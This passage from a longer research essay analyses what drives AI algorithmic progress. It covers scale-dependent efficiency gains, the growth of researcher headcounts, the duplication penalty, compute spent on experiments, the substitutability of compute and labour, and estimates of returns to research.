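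Nobody can check this directly, because matching a 10^23 FLOP Transformer would take an LSTM trained with about 10^27 FLOP, more than the largest known run of 2025. The experiments covered 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the estimate depends on what Epoch AI calls "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The slope could change at larger scales.

The latest version of the paper includes a test of how sensitive the total is to the slopes. If the difference between the two exponents is 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total for 2023 ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

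Tuning is probably a bigger problem than statistical error in the fit, which is small. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, that improvement matches the gain from using about eight times the compute, which is as large as the Transformer's whole advantage at small scale. Better settings for large LSTMs could therefore narrow the gap considerably. However, Gundlach's team trained on passages only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's team had found that part of the Transformer's better scaling comes from long passages. The experiments may therefore understate the Transformer's advantage.

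One earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve more steeply than LSTMs, but two earlier studies of language models found that different designs improve at similar rates with more data. The Transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but a figure in the thousands is a guess about models that nobody has trained.

### Other tests of scale dependence

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether limits on chip exports would stop algorithmic progress. They compared each new method with the one it replaced at two levels of compute. They called a method compute-independent if it helped about equally at both levels, and compute-dependent if it helped little or did harm at the lower level but helped a lot at the higher one.

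They classed the Transformer as compute-dependent and estimated from its original translation results that it cut the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50. They also put sparse attention and mixture of experts in this group. Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, cut compute by a factor of about 5 to 7. Mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, cut it by a factor of about 7. The compute-independent group included rotary position encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the same attention.

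Sanderson and colleagues tested the methods on two sizes of a small GPT model. The compute-independent methods together gave gains of up to 3.5-fold, while the compute-dependent ones made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. These results fit the classification, but two small models can't show how large the gains become at the frontier. The researchers also classified some methods by where developers use them, rather than by measuring how the gains change with compute. For example, they call sparse attention compute-dependent partly because it matters most for very long texts, which take a lot of compute to process.

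Mixture of experts matters most here, because Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant gain of at most twofold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies with much larger gains, one of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. If the studies are right, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the total than Gundlach's team estimated.

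Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested new designs at much larger scales. Their best design adds layers partway through training, which saves compute in the early stages, when the model is probably learning simpler patterns. At 10^20 FLOP, a standard Transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute as this design to reach the same loss. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit their scaling curves. Its loss matched the prediction, which corresponds to a 1.8-fold gain. They project a 2.7-fold gain at 10^25 FLOP.

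These figures imply that s is about 0.05, so ten times the compute raises the gain by only about 12 percent. With the LSTM and Transformer exponents, the same increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain from changing the Transformer can therefore also grow with compute, but much more slowly than the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately and suggest that earlier studies missed such effects because they did not do so. They also cite evidence that the Muon optimizer saves about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

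In reinforcement learning, an algorithmic gain sometimes can't be expressed as a multiple of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a model's score during this kind of training as an S-shaped curve with a ceiling. Some design choices affect how quickly the score approaches the ceiling, and others raise the ceiling itself. A method that learns slowly can overtake a faster one if its ceiling is higher. Once its score passes the faster method's ceiling, no amount of compute would let the faster method match it, so the gain has no finite value.

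It remains uncertain whether the gains from reinforcement learning as a whole depend on scale. Training can reinforce a model's successes only if the model first solves some problems by chance, and small models may rarely do so. Forethought expects the gains to grow with scale for this reason, but knows of no clean test. Such a test would be hard to design because reinforcement learning comes after several other stages of training, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how well its benefits carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

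### Why the factors no longer separate

In the basic model, effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, A × T, and the two factors are separate. With a scale-dependent method, A depends on T. If the gain grows as T^s, effective compute grows as T^(1+s). Doubling training compute then more than doubles effective compute, and part of the increase looks like better algorithms.

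Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which the algorithm never changes. Each year, a developer trains the same design, a modern Transformer with mixture of experts, and increases the compute 4.2-fold, as frontier developers have done. Compared with an LSTM, the design's efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year. Compared with a Transformer without experts, it doesn't rise, assuming that experts give a constant twofold gain. If compute grew only twofold a year, the apparent annual gain over the LSTM would fall to about 27 percent, and with constant compute it would be zero.

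Measured progress therefore depends on both the baseline method and the scale. According to Forethought's account of the earlier version's figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 at frontier compute, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so later progress at constant compute was much slower than the 13-month doubling time suggests.

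Slower chip improvement could therefore reduce measured algorithmic progress even if researchers ran as many experiments as before, because developers would immediately get less additional benefit from existing methods if training compute grew more slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. If T is 100 in arbitrary units, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further does nothing until T grows. With A at 1,000, doubling T to 200 raises capability fourfold, to 40,000. The formula is meant to illustrate complete dependence on scale, and the evidence does not support a dependence that strict. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a weaker dependence, in which algorithmic progress raises the exponent of the scaling law, so models with more compute gain by a larger multiple.

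### Gains that may not need more compute

The historical record may exaggerate how much algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when compute is growing quickly, developers have a reason to seek methods that work well in large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to seek methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists call this directed technical change. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that enough such methods exist.

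Better data is a more concrete possibility. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 study published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tested combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP each. At that scale, newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. Developers could therefore get large gains from data without very large training runs. As in Gundlach's experiments, the gains overlapped. Together, they raised efficiency about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

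The balance could differ at the frontier. Small models benefit from carefully filtered data because their capacity is limited, while a large model may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model has to train on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until unfiltered data works best. If so, some gains from data are larger at smaller scales, and slower compute growth would preserve them. The study of designs and datasets did not test synthetic data or text written by experts.

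Recent progress gives some support to the argument from data. Epoch AI noted in its early 2026 review that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than scale-dependent methods can, because those methods need more compute to produce larger gains.

Researchers might also find new methods that save a lot of compute at any scale, or ones that improve so steeply with scale that existing compute is enough. Anson Ho, who wrote the review, thinks both are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Forethought adds that more compute can make new methods easier to discover. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM in a large enough run, but in a small run the effects of tuning might hide the difference.

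By contrast, many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A single small experiment can't distinguish these from methods that improve with scale. To measure how a method's benefit changes with scale, researchers have to train models of several sizes, and the largest ones use most of the compute.

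## Researcher numbers and the computers researchers experiment on

Testing a new method at several scales takes both people and computing power, which are the main parts of research effort (R) in the two-level model. Both have grown quickly, but nobody has established how well one can replace the other. If research needs them in fixed proportions, slower growth in computing power would slow research no matter how many people developers hired.

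### Whom to count

The broadest count of AI researchers includes everyone who publishes on AI. In *Behind the Paper Explosion*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied computer science papers from 2010 to 2025. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so the number of papers equals the number of authors times their average output. On the field's main preprint server, growth in the number of authors accounted for 102.7 percent of the growth in AI papers, so output per author fell slightly.

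The number of AI authors grew 23.5 log points a year faster than the number of physics authors. A log point is a change of 0.01 in the natural logarithm, or roughly one percent. Unless the number of physics authors fell, the number of AI authors grew at least 23 percent a year. The number of AI researchers may have grown more slowly, because most newcomers to computer science on the server had already published elsewhere. Newcomers also wrote fewer papers on average than established authors.

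Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that over the long run AI publications and patents doubled every ten years, or about 7 percent a year, while computing resources doubled about every two. They argue that the input of researchers is crucial to explaining why output grew much more slowly than computing.

Leading laboratories have grown much faster than the field as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly growth factors of 2 for OpenAI, 2.4 for Anthropic and 1.4 for DeepMind. In 2023, Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770, according to The Information. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reported that OpenAI later planned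 to expand from about 4,500 people to 8,000 by the end of 2026, a factor of about 1.8.

Many of these employees don't do research. Epoch AI found that the laboratories' job postings grew mostly in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Total headcount has therefore probably grown faster than the number of researchers, though developers don't publish the figures needed to confirm this.

How productive researchers appear to be depends heavily on which headcount is used. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If the number of people responsible grows 23 percent a year, the average contribution per person to that steady growth rate falls by 19 percent a year and is 54 percent of its original level after three years. If the number grows 2.3-fold a year, as OpenAI's staff did after ChatGPT's release, the average contribution falls by 57 percent a year, to 8 percent of its original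 level after three years. Estimates of the returns to research also depend on which headcount is used.

Counting only laboratory staff leaves out the outside work they build on, as Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, shortcuts between layers that drew heavily on computer vision research. But counting every vision paper would include a great deal of work with no bearing on language models. Ideas from outside the large companies may also be less useful on average, because their inventors often cannot test them at frontier scale. An accurate count would weight researchers by how much they contribute to frontier methods, but nobody has measured those weights.

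### The duplication penalty

Even with a perfect count of researchers, doubling their number may not double the rate of progress. The duplication penalty λ represents this effect. At λ = 0.5, four times as many researchers produce twice the rate of progress, and a hundred times as many produce ten times the rate. At λ = 0.8, four times as many produce about three times the rate.

Past growth rates alone cannot establish λ. In the model, efficiency grows at the proportional rate δ R^λ A^(−β). For that rate to stay constant while R and A both grow, R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β, so the data determine only the ratio of λ to β. A history that fits λ = 1 and β = 1 fits λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 equally well. But if a laboratory suddenly quadrupled its research effort, efficiency would grow four times as fast under the first pair of values and only twice as fast under the second.

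Counting papers does not help either, because two papers that contain the same idea count as two. Li and colleagues found that papers rose almost in proportion to authors, but this does not rule out a penalty.

Duplication is easier to see among AI agents, because they leave a record of every step. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library in a lower-level language. Two of them started from the same version, chose the same next feature and submitted nearly identical code two minutes apart, with identical scores. Both noticed the overlap afterwards, but another followed. In *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached performance milestones sooner than a single laboratory did. The three cost $280 in total, compared with $92 for the single laboratory, and some of their work was redundant.

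Coordination can reduce the loss. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organizing four agents trying to speed up programs for AI chips. Sharing results beat independent work in five of the seven comparisons where the agents produced working code. Sharing results and assigning each agent a research role beat independent work in all seven, by 2 to 27 percent. These experiments do not give a value for λ, and AI agents may repeat one another more than people do because copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. But the results suggest that λ depends on how a laboratory organizes its work, so forecasters cannot treat it as fixed.

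The formula also implies that, with any λ above zero, enough researchers would produce progress at any speed. Ho and Whitfill object that even an infinite number of excellent researchers could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to finish and some discoveries have to come in order.

A thought experiment from Tadepalli exposes another weakness of the standard model. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Suppose one student working alone makes a hundredth of Radford's progress. With λ = 1, a hundred students match him. With λ = 0.5, it takes 10,000, because their combined progress grows only with the square root of their number. The duplication penalty raises the number of students needed, but in the model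 enough students can always match him.

Tadepalli finds this implausible and proposes a model in which research consists of many tasks that all must be done. Some workers can do only some of the tasks, and adding more of these workers doesn't help with the others. He built the model for AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to students. If nobody on the team can do the hardest tasks, the team produces nothing, however large it is. If students do half the tasks and Radford does the rest, even an unlimited number of students raises the team's output to at most 5.9 times what Radford would achieve alone, under Tadepalli's central assumption about how far one task can make up for another.

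The example is a little unfair to the standard model, because students learn, and a large enough group would include some who eventually match Radford. But a laboratory that triples its staff over a year or two does not triple the number of people who can do the hardest work, so its growth in headcount will overstate its growth in research effort.

### What experiments cost

Researchers can rarely tell from theory alone whether a change to a model's design, data or training method will help, so they train models to find out. Because small tests can mislead, some of those models have to be large. Josephson writes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that a central disagreement about how fast research could go without more chips is whether the most important advances need a lot of compute to demonstrate.

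Developers use far more computing for research and development than for the final training runs of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
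| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals come from company documents and press reports, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. For the Chinese models, they divided training compute by the speed that chips typically sustain to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI started from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s that ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, which is most of the roughly $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

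The remaining 77 to 90 percent is an upper limit on experiment compute, because it also covers synthetic data and models the companies never released. These percentages are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs, so experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the frontier can copy what works and skip some exploration, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for one family of video models. Without that family, the company's share would be about 12 percent.

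Experiment compute has grown faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. R&D's share fell from roughly three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half of compute in 2025, as OpenAI served more customers. R&D compute therefore grew only about threefold in 2025, while total capacity grew about 4.5-fold. Staff grew a little over twofold a year, so OpenAI had perhaps 1.3 to 1.5 times as much R&D compute per employee at the end of 2025 as a year earlier.

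Better chips contributed only part of this growth. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year measured in H100-equivalents, and roughly tripled measured in electrical power. On a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of the growth came from getting more computation out of each watt, and the rest came from using more power.

### What researchers expect from more labour

AI researchers expect computing to limit their work. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that their employer gained 30 digital copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 times as much labour. The company would have enough additional compute to run the copies, but its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual pace.

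Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that research was already short of compute, with jobs waiting to run. The researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. If progress were a simple power of labour, the exponent would be between 0.10 and 0.44, since 900^0.10 is about 2 and 900^0.44 is about 20. This exponent reflects both the duplication penalty and the shortage of compute, so it is not an estimate of λ.

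The researchers disagreed about how much more progress careful thought could get from the same compute. Some expected large gains from choosing experiments better, stopping bad ones early and avoiding subtle mistakes, such as running an experiment that answers the wrong question. Others thought that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do.

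More labour would help small experiments most, because they usually take longer to program than to run. Large experiments would gain less, because developers have usually already found the programming errors in smaller runs. Small experiments can't always replace large ones, however. One researcher suggested that training on human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4, may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so researchers who tested it only on small models could have rejected it.

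The interviews date from March 2024, and Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts. It considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress. Their numbers are guesses about a situation nobody had experienced, but they knew firsthand what delayed their own projects.

Companies with little compute offer some evidence that ingenuity can partly replace it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of DeepSeek, which invented a form of attention that needs less memory and a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A shortage of compute gives a laboratory a reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it. Laboratories with more compute, however, can test more ideas at the scale where they will use them. Better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation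 Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out, so the same chips can run more of them.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Two brands of petrol are almost interchangeable, so a small price difference makes buyers switch to the cheaper one, and σ is very high. A haulage company needs one driver for each lorry even if lorries become cheaper, so σ for lorries and drivers is zero.

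A common formula for research effort with constant σ is

R = (γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is experiment compute, L is labour and γ sets the weight on compute. The table applies it with equal weights, starting from equal amounts of both inputs, and shows how much research effort rises if labour grows and compute does not.

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
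|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 1.50× | 5.5× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47× | 4.6× | No limit |
| 1 | 1.41× | 3.2× | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40× | 2.8× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.33× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Below σ = 1, labour and compute are complements, so a fixed supply of compute caps research effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that at ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83), unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The cap falls quickly as σ declines, and at σ = 0.5 unlimited labour only doubles research effort.

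At σ = 1, each input's share of spending stays the same regardless of prices and equals its elasticity. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for 59 to 75 percent of research spending at frontier laboratories, and take two thirds as their central figure. One percent less experiment compute would then cancel the benefit of about two percent more researchers, though this ratio holds only for small changes or if σ is one. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also concluded that deep-learning research depends more on computing equipment than ordinary research depends on its capital.

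### Two answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The method relies on relative prices. Computing became much cheaper over the decade, while wages did not. If compute and labour replace each other easily, laboratories should have responded by using far more compute per employee. A laboratory that minimizes its costs follows

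ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. Compute per employee should then rise fourfold if σ is 2, twofold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ as the slope of this line, and allowed each company its own constant.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which means that they are strong substitutes. Compute per employee had risen by a larger proportion than relative prices had changed.

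This version treats an operation as equally useful in every year. But a test that was close to frontier scale in 2016 would be tiny beside the models of 2024, so a researcher may need more compute every year to learn as much. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a laboratory can afford, E = xK/T. Here T is the compute used in training and x allows for learning from smaller tests. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, x is 1,000. The equation becomes

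ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

If σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed number of near-frontier experiments, so compute per employee has to grow in step with the size of training runs. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two versions disagree because they imply opposite trends in prices. The price of an operation fell relative to wages, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because training runs grew faster than operations became cheaper. Labour's share of spending fell in both versions. Firms treat inputs as substitutes if they shift spending towards one as it gets cheaper, and as complements if they spend a growing share on one as it gets more expensive.

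Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Excluding 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in relative price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

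They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is fair for the second column of estimates but overstates the similarity in the first. With a different calculation of compute prices, the raw-compute estimate falls to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. With data from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49 with a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be one or less.

The second column rests on the weakest data, although it looks more stable. Laboratories do not publish yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and it puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation, but for this reason the close fit is weak evidence that it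 is right. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot.

The ratio of a third also conflicts with Denain and Wu's finding that everything other than final runs took about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in the same year, partly because OpenAI's own category of "training" seems to include much more than final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect either estimate, since it would change only the constant in the equations, but a ratio that rose or fell over the decade would bias both.

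Other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. Prices may also have followed demand rather than caused it. If researchers become better at using compute, for example, both their wages and their use of compute will rise.

There is reason to doubt both versions. If the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left the estimate of σ unchanged, but it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The near-frontier version assumes that x stays fixed. If researchers have become better at predicting large runs from small ones, they need less compute per experiment than that version implies. Even with a fixed x, a laboratory that spends half as much on experiments as on its final run can run 500 experiments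 at a thousandth of the final run's size, whether that final run costs $1 million or $100 million. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### An experiment to settle it

A laboratory could measure directly how well compute and researchers substitute for each other by assigning resources at random. Ho and Whitfill propose giving different researchers different compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving some teams more people, some more compute and some more of both.

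Varying both inputs would also help measure λ. In the formula above, doubling labour and compute together doubles research effort whatever σ is, so the rate of progress should rise by a factor of 2^λ. If teams with twice as much of both progressed only 1.4 times as fast, λ would be about 0.5. The results of teams given more of only one input could then be used to estimate σ. If labour and compute had to be used in fixed proportions, these teams would do no better than teams with the original resources.

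Such an experiment would be expensive, and only a few companies have enough compute to run it near the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

However, doubling labour may be too small a change to show whether people and compute are moderate complements or strong substitutes. By the table of substitution elasticities, twice the labour raises research effort 1.33-fold at σ = 0.5 and 1.47-fold at σ = 2.58, a difference that would be hard to detect because research output is so irregular. With ten times the labour, the increases are 1.8-fold and 4.6-fold. An experiment with modest changes could show whether research needs people and compute in nearly fixed proportions,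 but the finer distinction would take much larger changes, which cost the most to test.

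## Building on earlier results

Researchers usually build on theories, code, datasets and trained models from earlier projects. This stock of results is the last of the five factors. As it grows, it helps the researchers who add to it, because any number of people can use a result at the same time. It also makes their work harder, because a result that has already been found can't be discovered again.

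### Two effects in one exponent

Earlier results save researchers work. Someone testing a new kind of attention can start from published training code, and a developer can use one model to write training data for the next. But earlier results also make further progress harder, because the easy discoveries run out. Tadepalli cites the Chinchilla correction and the removal of duplicated text from web data as easy gains that nobody can get again.

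In the equation dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), the exponent 1 − β is the net result of both effects. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency brings tools that make researchers twice as productive, but makes the remaining discoveries 1.41 times as hard to find. The same researchers then add efficiency 1.41 times as fast as before (2/1.41), which corresponds to a β of 0.5 because 2^0.5 is 1.41. But the level of efficiency has doubled, so its proportional growth rate falls by 29 percent. Proportional growth can therefore slow even when earlier results help more than they hinder. They hinder more than they help only when β is above one.

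Economists first studied this question for whole economies. In Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, β is zero and λ is one, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the number of researchers had risen for decades without faster growth, and his model allows β to be positive. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used US data in which research input grew 5.15 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, or almost thirtyfold. Under Romer's assumptions, productivity growth should also have risen almost thirtyfold. Instead, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital) grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year.

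The series comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In their best-known example, Moore's law, they found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In natural logarithms, doubling transistor counts every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year, and an 18-fold rise in researchers over four decades is about 7 percent a year. Steady growth requires R^λ to grow as fast as A^β, so β for chips is about 0.2 if λ is one. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated a β of 3.1. Ideas became harder to find in both cases. Each doubling of transistor counts added far less difficulty than each doubling of productivity in the whole economy, but transistor counts doubled so much more often that research on chips had to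 grow faster, by about 7 percent a year compared with about 5 percent for the whole economy.

These estimates assume that the research Bloom and colleagues counted is the research that produced the gains. When Erdil and colleagues tested this for US productivity, they could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Productivity and research input rose so closely together that 67 years of data amount to only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues also cite a 2021 critique by Guzey and colleagues, which found that reasonable changes in which researchers are counted affect the results, especially for Moore's law.

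In 2009 Benjamin Jones, another economist, described a further drawback of accumulated results, which he called the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute to a mature field, so they train for longer, specialize more narrowly and rely more on teams. The model has no separate term for this burden, which would appear as a higher β or as less research effort from each new person. Software libraries relieve some of it, because programmers can use them without knowing how they work inside.

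### Progress with constant effort

Suppose that λ and β are both one and research effort never changes. The equation becomes dA/dt = δR, and its solution is

A(t) = A₀ + δRt

Efficiency rises in a straight line. If it starts at 1 and gains 1 each year, it reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven. The doublings take one, two and four years, so each takes twice as long as the last.

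For any other positive β, A^β rises in a straight line, and each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. The table shows efficiency under constant effort for four values of β. In every case, efficiency starts at 1 with the same growth rate, which would triple it each year if it lasted.

| β | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Length of each doubling, relative to the last |
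|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 243 | 59,049 | The same |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 14 | 42 | 1.41 times |
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 12 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 8 times |

Accumulation alone therefore sustains exponential growth only if β is zero or less. If β is positive, research effort must also keep growing. If λ and β both equal one, effort would have to triple every year to keep efficiency tripling.

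The value of β also determines how quickly progress fades when effort stops growing. If progress starts at a tripling each year, its growth rate halves after 1/(1.1β) years, which is 11 months if β is one. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a β of 0.32 for software, so the halving takes almost three years. GATE's developers allow for about tenfold uncertainty in this value, so the halving could take from about a year to most of a decade. Forecasters need β itself to estimate how soon a shortage of chips or researchers would noticeably slow progress, but steady past growth reveals only the ratio of β to λ.

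### Returns to research

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. To estimate it, write g_A for the proportional growth rate of efficiency and g_R for that of research effort. The model gives g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β). Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ g_R − β g_A

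If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, so

λ/β = g_A / g_R

The returns are then the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimated them for OpenAI in the years after it released ChatGPT. In natural logarithms, its spending on compute grew by about 1.3 a year and its staff by 0.85. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research effort grew by 1.15 a year. They put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1 a year, a threefold gain, and dividing this by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues made a rougher version of the same calculation, in which efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the returns are exactly one.

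The formula can fail badly if growth is not steady. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, is the clearest example because its developers log their work in unusual detail. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day, and efficiency by the program's Elo rating, converted into an equivalent saving of computing time. Between 2013 and 2024, testing grew 23 percent a year and efficiency 55 percent, so dividing the second rate by the first gives returns of 2.4. Fitting the whole model to 255 measurements gave a λ of 0.392 and a β of 0.476, for returns of only 0.83. With those returns, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 percent growth in efficiency. Under the fitted model, most of Stockfish's recent pace is therefore temporary, whereas simple division assumes it will last.

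Published estimates for other fields rest on much less data. For four of these fields, Erdil and colleagues combined a single average rate of progress with author counts and broad prior assumptions about λ and β. Ho and Whitfill used paper counts in the same way.

| Field | Source | Measure of effort | Returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Erdil and colleagues | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25 | |
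| Chess (Stockfish) | Erdil and colleagues | Tests | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
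| Language models, training | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Language models, mostly running | Tadepalli | Laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

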